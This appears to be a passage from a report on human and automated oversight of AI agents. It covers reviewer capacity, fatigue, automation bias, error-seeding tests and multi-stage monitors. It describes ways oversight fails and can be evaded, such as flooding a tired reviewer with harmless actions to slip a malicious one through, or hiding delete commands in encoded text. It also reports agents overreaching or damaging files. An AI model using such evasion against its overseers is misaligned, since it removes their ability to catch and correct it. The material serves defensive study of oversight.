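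A queue can form even when fewer than 120 actions arrive each hour, because some arrive close together and some take longer to check. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time W between an action's arrival and the end of its check:

W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

The service rate is the number of actions the reviewer can check in an hour, here 120.

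| Actions arriving per hour | Share of the agent's actions | How busy the reviewer is | Average time to wait and be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 45% | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 54% | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 118.8 | 59.4% | 99% | 50 minutes |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the load from 108 to 118.8 actions an hour adds 10% to the work but multiplies the average time by ten. Keeping reviewers busy every minute of the day therefore makes reviews very late. By the same formula, a company that wants an average of two minutes can send one reviewer at most 90 actions an hour.

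The formula assumes that actions arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that one reviewer checks them in order of arrival, without tiring or taking breaks, and that check times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to the first hour of a shift.

The delay depends heavily on how much check times vary. If every check took exactly 30 seconds, actions arriving at 108 an hour would take an average of 2.75 minutes each, including the wait, instead of five. Real check times probably vary more than the formula assumes. Suppose 95 checks in 100 take 15 seconds and the other five take five and a quarter minutes. The average check still lasts 30 seconds, but the average time including the wait rises to more than 13 minutes. A reviewer who examines one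 suspicious action closely delays every action behind it, and so has a reason not to look closely.

The formula also assumes that the agent sends actions at the same rate however long the queue gets. An agent that pauses for each answer has only one request waiting, so its queue can't grow, but it may be idle for much of the day. An agent that keeps working while it waits adds to its exposure until the reviewer answers.

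A second reviewer helps more when both reviewers share a single queue. With 200 actions an hour, the average time for an action to get through a shared queue and be reviewed is about 1.6 minutes. If each reviewer has a separate queue of 100 an hour, the average rises to three minutes, because one reviewer may have nothing to do while the other falls behind.

### How many agents one person can supervise

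Researchers who study how people work with robots approach the workload from the other side and ask how many machines one person can supervise. Their term for this number is *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who developed the measure in the early 2000s, worked it out from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. Then

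fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose the coding agent works for three minutes, taking ten actions, before it needs a person, and the person needs one minute to review the result and give the next instruction. The fan-out is 3/1 + 1, or four agents. While the first agent works, the person spends a minute on each of the other three and returns to the first just as it needs attention.

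This leaves no time to work out what has happened since the last visit. If the reviewer needs an extra minute to recall what the agent was doing and see what has changed, interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls to 2.5, which in practice means two agents. If the reviewer checks all ten actions at 30 seconds each, the fan-out falls to 1.6, and they can manage only one agent. Catching up probably also takes longer with more agents, because the reviewer has been away from each one for longer and has more jobs to confuse it with.

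The formula treats the agents' needs as perfectly regular. If three minutes and one minute are only averages, and the actual times vary as randomly as in the queueing formula, several of the four agents will sometimes need the reviewer at once. With this variation, an agent waits about a minute on average each time it needs the reviewer, and spends a fifth of its time waiting.

In a 2008 study, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell modelled how many drones one person can control. When they included the time drones spend waiting for help, the predicted number fell by up to 67%. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator did not realise a drone needed help. Even in a highly automated arrangement, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

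Neglect time is harder to measure for an AI agent than for a robot. An operator can see that a robot has driven into a wall, but an agent that has misread its task may spend an hour producing work that looks fine. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred early, long before its symptoms appeared. An operator who measures neglect time by when the work starts to look bad will therefore overestimate it.

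In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people building agents between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. They report that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and they interpret these limits as a deliberate choice to give up some capability for control. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for a person often does little harm.

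The survey measured how often companies plan for a person to step in, but did not test whether that person notices mistakes. Ten steps may be ten database look-ups or ten large changes to a program. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The OpenAI researchers who run 16 or more agents at once need a neglect time at least 15 times as long as the interaction time. If each visit takes two minutes, every agent has to work acceptably for at least half an hour without anyone checking it. The coding agent would take 100 actions in half an hour.

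### Attention fails before time runs out

Queueing and fan-out calculations measure only review time. An action counts as safe once the reviewer has spent 30 seconds on it, even if the reviewer looked at an error and missed it. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s.

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied sustained attention because of wartime concern that radar operators were failing to notice submarines. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the decline in detection happened within the first hour.

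In Mackworth's test, one movement in 150 was a double jump. If the coding agent makes an error at one step in 200, a reviewer who checks 120 actions an hour meets an error about every 100 minutes. Mackworth's percentages don't carry over to this reviewer, because a log entry stays on the screen, while a double jump is gone in a second. The decline in performance over time probably does carry over, and the remedies may too. Performance held up much better when people worked in half-hour spells with rests between them, or when someone told them each time whether they had caught the signal.

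Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare, even for a reviewer who isn't tired. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who have answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row tend to stop searching sooner.

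Some of those misses were slips of the finger. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that the effect largely vanished in a simple search when people could correct their last answer. Two years later, Wolfe, Horowitz and Michael Van Wert allowed the same correction with more realistic luggage, and people still missed many of the rare targets. An "undo" button for approvals is worth having if the agent waits a few seconds before acting, but it only helps reviewers who notice the error just after clicking.

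*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students flying a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the rest had only the gauges. The experimenters told those with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

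A coding agent's final report that "all tests pass" gives its reviewer the same sort of advice. The students were not professionals and the aid was nothing like a modern AI model, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that people with accurate gauges in front of them were worse at noticing events when they had the aid.

### How much of the work gets reviewed

Some recent studies of people reviewing AI's work measure volume by counting the changes a person looked at or commented on. In others, researchers plant or reconstruct an error and check whether the person finds it. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe, and volume is only indirect evidence of that.

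The most detailed study of volume, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025 while the number of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

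| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but on these figures the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by only about a tenth per reviewer. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. If reviewers had doubled their careful reading, they would probably have commented more, though some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

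According to the queueing formula, an overloaded company can add reviewers, speed up the checks, accept longer waits or send less work to review. This company did all four to some extent, but mostly it sent less work to review. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved code to the merge. This threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The threshold for all merged changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more and more of them bypassed the slow queue. These times include writing the code, so they overstate the wait for a reviewer.

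The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85% and the share of reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly, though He and colleagues describe both rates as flat. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. Developers also did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes disproportionately often in the next week or two.

This is decent evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse, but it doesn't show that the thinner review was good enough. A steady merge rate means little if approval has become easier, and a revert happens only after somebody notices a defect and decides to undo the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They regard the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many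 new code repositories.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, roughly the same share as before coding agents appeared. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how people treat its code.

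The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. Among repositories active throughout the period, it fell to 40%. Fleet operators' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is surprising because outsiders know the code less well. Like the other two studies, it counts reviews and doesn't measure how many errors got through.

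### How many errors reviewers find

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured oversight quality directly by asking 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, with no stated time limit.

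They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Most of those who failed had done some checking:

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 |

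Two further defects were resolved in other ways. The main reason people missed defects was that their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. The participant had to think of that test. In five attempts, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

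Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much. In 34 of 43 failed attempts (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's work on different tasks.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it took to fix the code. But a company that sizes its review team by how fast people usually finish may be basing its plan on reviews that missed defects. Counting clicks and keystrokes would also be misleading, because successful participants spent 62% of their time not typing, probably reading or thinking, compared with 43% for the others.

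A visible failure may make people more alert for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

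Reviewers at work might do better or worse than 39%. Some participants were beginners, and one remarked that the tasks felt low-stakes. A professional working on a familiar program should catch more. But a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one. Errors are usually much rarer in real work, and the luggage experiments suggest that people would then miss a larger share of them. Results also varied by task, from 8% resolved to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

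Passi and Singh examine why a defect can survive a competent check. In the biology laboratory they observed, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "leg on the ground" or "leg in the air". The lead researcher's check was a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, he can see in seconds that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the legs still alternate, but each label is on the wrong frame. The error with the single fly was equally hard to notice, because that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed of the group.

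These cases are evidence about the quality of review, but they come from one laboratory and don't include the share of errors that reviewers missed. They also show that checking work well depends heavily on knowing the subject. Someone who had never studied how flies walk would not know that the legs should alternate.

Some records are too long to review this closely. Wang and colleagues left seven out of their study because each ran to more than 200,000 characters, which they thought was too long for a person or a model to read in one pass. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 200,000 characters take more than two hours. A reviewer who read only the end would save time but miss the early steps where most of the errors began.

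### What reviewing does to the reviewer

All these estimates treat the reviewer's skill as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A reviewer of agents also has to approve a stream of routine requests, which encourages quick, automatic answers. People don't easily switch to careful reasoning when something unusual turns up.

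Experienced developers already take shortcuts of this kind. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may also affect training. AI developers often train models on people's feedback, so approving poor work could reinforce it.

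The argument for long-term decline comes from a position paper and rests mostly on studies of older forms of automation, self-reports, and early studies of AI use in tasks such as essay writing. None of this evidence tracks the same reviewers of agents over several years. The coding experiment supports one step of the argument, that a reviewer whose programming skill faded would probably catch less. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people checked the agents' work.

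Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents and to help reviewers catch up on what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised in the work itself. All of this takes up review time. If rest and practice take a quarter of the example reviewer's hours, average capacity falls from 120 actions an hour to 90. Actions arriving at 108 an hour, which previously took five minutes each to clear, would then form a queue that keeps growing.

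Some evidence suggests that reviewers can improve, at least in the short run. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from suspecting a trap, as one participant did. Reviewers in ordinary jobs seldom get such feedback, because nobody knows which defects they missed.

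## Choosing which actions a person reviews

A reviewer who can handle 90 actions an hour without long waits sees fewer than half of the 200 actions the coding agent takes in that time. If the company runs a thousand such agents, the reviewer sees about one action in 2,200. Somebody has to decide which actions the reviewer sees, and the harness applies that decision to every action.

### Scores, thresholds and costs

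Usually, fixed rules or an automated monitor give each action a risk score. The harness sends a person every action whose score reaches a threshold and lets the rest run. Lowering the threshold produces fewer *missed dangers* (harmful actions that no person sees) but more *false alarms* (safe actions that take up a person's time).

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful action run, F the cost of a review, and r the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action. A review is worthwhile when

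p × r × M > F.

If a harmful action costs 50 times as much as a review and the reviewer never misses one, the company should escalate any action with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. If the reviewer catches only 39%, the share of silent defects that people resolved in the coding experiment, the threshold rises to about 5%. Actions with a 2% to 5% chance of being harmful need some other protection, such as tighter permissions.

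A risk score of 60 out of 100 can be read as a 60% chance of harm only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes. When the reviewer is busy, reviewing one action means skipping another, so the company should rank actions by p × r × M and send the top 90 each hour.

### Learning to defer

Researchers call the general problem *learning to defer*. An older method, rejection learning, passes a case to a person whenever the model has low confidence in its answer. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two actions. The model has a 50% chance of judging the first correctly, and the person has a 60% chance. For the second, the chances are 65% and 95%. Rejection learning would send the first action to the person because the model's confidence is lower there. But the second should go to the person, because review raises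 the chance of a correct judgment by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add limits on how much each person can review. In their method, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right, and a second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to get as many right as possible without exceeding anyone's daily limit. Without the limits, it would send everything to the best reviewer. Training for both models gives more weight to cases where a mistake is more serious.

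DeCCaF was tested on fraud alerts from a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. In the central scenario, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and the simulation did not include fatigue.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that tracks how many cases the person has already handled. That count determines the person's assumed accuracy, which rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% by the tenth image the person labels, then drops to 85% by the 75th and 72% by the 100th. A hard case may therefore go to the person early in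 a session and to the model later. The designer also sets upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work.

FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every split of the work that Zhang and colleagues tried. These people were also simulated and did not recover from fatigue during a session, so the experiments show that planning for fatigue improves accuracy if fatigue roughly follows the assumed curve.

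Both methods learn from past cases with known answers. A bank eventually finds out which applications were fraudulent, but a company may never find out whether an agent's change to a configuration file was a mistake.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to coding agents. Turan wrote 125 actions, weighted towards hard cases, and labelled each one himself. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. The set includes disguised attacks, such as a delete command hidden in encoded text, and harmless actions that look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the software can rebuild.

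Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. Turan then assigned these costs:

| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs unreviewed | Cost if a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost every action, because no threshold caught all the dangerous actions without also flagging nearly all the safe ones. A stronger scoring model could safely let through only a small fraction of the actions. Turan notes that he chose the 50-to-1 ratio himself and that a lower ratio would move the threshold.

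Reviewers can disagree about how to label an action. Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly compliant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The number of actions labeled safe ranged from 45 to 87 across the personas. Three engineers might show a different level of agreement.

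He then adds fatigue. If ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviewed. The chance of catching one drops to 80% at the 35th action and 20% at the 65th, then stays there. If this reviewer receives all 125 actions, a dangerous action among roughly the last 60 has only a 20% chance of being caught.

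| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | When everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, escalating fewer actions to the reviewer makes the agent safer, up to a point. Turan states that he simulated the fatigue and that the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. The study involved no human reviewers. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, so real reviewers would probably let more unsafe actions through.

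The best share in Turan's study, 64%, would be far too high for ordinary work, where perhaps one action in 200 is an error. Two thirds of the actions in the study were dangerous, so even a perfect scorer would have had to escalate 66% of them.

The result also depends on the order of review. In the model, extra escalations do harm only because they come before some of the dangerous actions and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer took the highest-risk actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would do no harm, and escalating everything would be the safest policy. This isn't possible when an agent waits for each answer, because its actions arrive in the order of the work, but a team that audits a day's log can sort it by risk before starting.

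An attacker can tire a reviewer with many harmless actions and hide a malicious one among them. In Turan's simulation with a reviewer capacity of 25, when the policy escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the policy escalates 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has added about 100. The second policy protects the company only if the malicious action still scores above its higher escalation threshold.

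### Evidence from people

A proper test would vary how many actions people review, keep the dangers the same, and run long enough to tire them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did the first two. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

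One group reviewed all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the seven that overreached. For a second group, a language model decided eight harmless actions and sent the group the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group approved 46.1% of those seven, a difference small enough to be chance. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 requests each, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones that reached them. The comparison with this third group is less secure because Yan added people to it after random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the requests that their own rules sent them.

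Cutting the number of requests did not make people review the remaining ones more carefully. This doesn't contradict Turan, because the session had only 18 decisions and took about 11 minutes, while fatigue in his main example starts at 25 decisions.

A longer test comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to the website Hyrax, people in the test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 gives 100% at the start and 50% after 50 requests. The catch rate did fall during sessions, but it was low even at the start. If r is 5%, as it was late in sessions, and harm costs 50 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile only when an action is at least 40% likely to be harmful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used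 the test to support a change that lets software approve most commands by default. People in long sessions may also have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue.

Reviewers of real code also grow more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. People approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

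Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' work because the agents improved, which would make the change sensible. Yu and colleagues think habit is a better explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so its results can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

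### Samples, plans and irreversible steps

A company can also choose actions without scoring each one. For the coding agent's 400-action job, the options compare as follows:

| What the person reviews | Number of reviews | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 400 | Whatever a tired reviewer misses |
| A random 5% | About 20 | Most single harmful actions |
| The plan | 1 | Departures from the plan |
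| Irreversible steps | Depends on the job | Steps that nobody recognised as irreversible |

If a person reviews a random 5% of an agent's actions, a single harmful action has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the agent takes n harmful actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 actions and passes 95% at 59. Random sampling will therefore probably miss a one-off harm such as a leaked database, but it is likely to reveal a repeated one, such as a week of mishandled invoices. If reviewers recognise only 39% of the harmful actions they see, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls to about 33%.

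Sampling is useful alongside a threshold because reviewers who rely on a threshold alone never see the actions with low scores. If a reviewer checks 300 random actions that the harness let through and correctly finds no harm in any of them, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such actions are harmful.

Approving a plan takes only one review, and people seem to take it more seriously than approving single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't show that they catch 39% of dangerous plans.

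The agent can also depart from a good plan. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 58 of the original errors arose outside the scoping and planning stages, mostly while the agent was carrying out a step, so even a perfect review of the plan would have missed them. The harness can catch some departures by comparing the agent's actions with the plan. If the plan lists the five files the agent will edit, the harness can send an edit to a sixth file to a person for review. It can't make this comparison if the plan only says "fix the billing bug".

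Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often.

When a person reviews only irreversible steps, their time goes to the actions that can't be corrected later. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The harness sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, so this works only if it sorts them correctly.

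The name of an action is often a poor guide to what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Yan tested how well a language model could use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as "deletes something". When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the figure for everyday tools would probably be lower.

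Even when the harness stops at the right step, the request may not show what is wrong with it. In an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the request showed:

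| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which took time to read. At these speeds, a reviewer could make about 220 quick decisions an hour, or 108 with the linked history. If every action were equally likely to be harmful, the quick decisions would stop more harm, because 45% of 220 is more than 76% of 108. Fuller requests are therefore worth the extra time mainly when the harness has already picked out the riskier actions. For irreversible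 steps, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the request should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

### Signs that review has stopped working

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though it is a reason to investigate.

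There is other evidence that people stop reading. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and failed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge; some involved both. All 290 reports involve damage, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes none.

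Yu and colleagues suggest checking long runs of approvals. The length at which a run becomes suspicious depends on how often actions deserve refusal. If one action in 20 deserves refusal, a careful reviewer will approve 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. If it is one in 200, this will happen 61% of the time, so a run that long is very weak evidence of careless review.

Falling review times are another warning sign if the company measures only the time a person spends looking at each action. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, while comments became scarcer. They think changes were waiting longer in a queue and then getting less attention. A company that tracked only the total time might have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more thorough.

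Asking the reviewers is not much help. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often did not notice lapses in their oversight.

### Seeded-error tests

The most direct way to check a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

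For an agent, the tester writes harmful requests that resemble real ones, including some that are harmful only because of earlier steps. The harness adds them to the reviewer's normal queue at random times and blocks them whatever the reviewer decides, so a missed test request does no damage. The tester should also track how many safe requests the reviewer refuses, since someone who refuses everything will catch every harmful one. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when. Telling them afterwards what they missed may improve their checking, as similar feedback seemed to do in the coding experiment.

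The number of seeds determines how precise the estimate is. If a reviewer catches a share q of n seeds, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

| Seeds | Margin if the reviewer catches half | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% |
| 30 | ±18 points | 10% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |

Ten planted errors can show that a reviewer isn't paying attention, but little else. About 100 give a useful estimate of the share caught, either by one person or for one kind of error. A team can reach 100 sooner by pooling its results, but the average may hide one reviewer who misses nearly all of them.

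Seeds should also be rare, because people catch more errors when errors are common, as the luggage experiments showed. At 90 reviews an hour and one seed in every hundred requests, collecting 100 seeds takes about 111 hours, or 14 eight-hour days. Seeding one request in ten cuts this to 11 hours but would probably overstate how well the reviewer catches rare errors.

The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If a reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors and stopped 12 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 20 real errors, and eight of them got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may well be harder to spot, since a tester can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

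If the tester also records when in a shift each seed appeared, the company can measure how its own reviewers tire and use that instead of Turan's assumed curve. This takes more seeds than measuring a single average. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%, the company would need about 100 seeds early in the shift and 100 late in it.

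## Automated monitors and limits on what the agent may do

Even if a company chooses well which actions a person reviews, the rest run without human review. The company can have software check those actions or restrict the agent so that fewer of them need checking.

### From the log to an alert

Partnership on AI uses the term *real-time failure detection* for automated monitoring that flags anomalies in an agent's behaviour as they occur and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. It warns that this can cost about as much as running the agent. Designers can save money by monitoring in stages. A cheap program checks everything, and each later stage uses more computing power on the few cases that the previous stage flagged.

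Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a week, one session contains a serious violation, and each stage passes on a real violation 90% of the time. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Sessions examined | Harmless sessions flagged | Chance that the violation gets through to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Model that reads the session | About 1,000 | 20 | 81% |
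| Model that investigates further | About 20 | 2 | 73% |

A person then reviews two or three alerts instead of 10,000 sessions. But the violation has a 27% chance of never reaching that person, because any stage can drop it.

OpenAI described a system of this kind on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. In the second, an AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the third, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth stage compares the transcript with network logs before OpenAI alerts a person.

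OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample is much more useful for estimating how many violations the probes miss than for catching them. If the later stages found three violations in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total. But if the probes miss one violation in five, the sample raises the share of violations that reach the second stage only from 80% to 81%.

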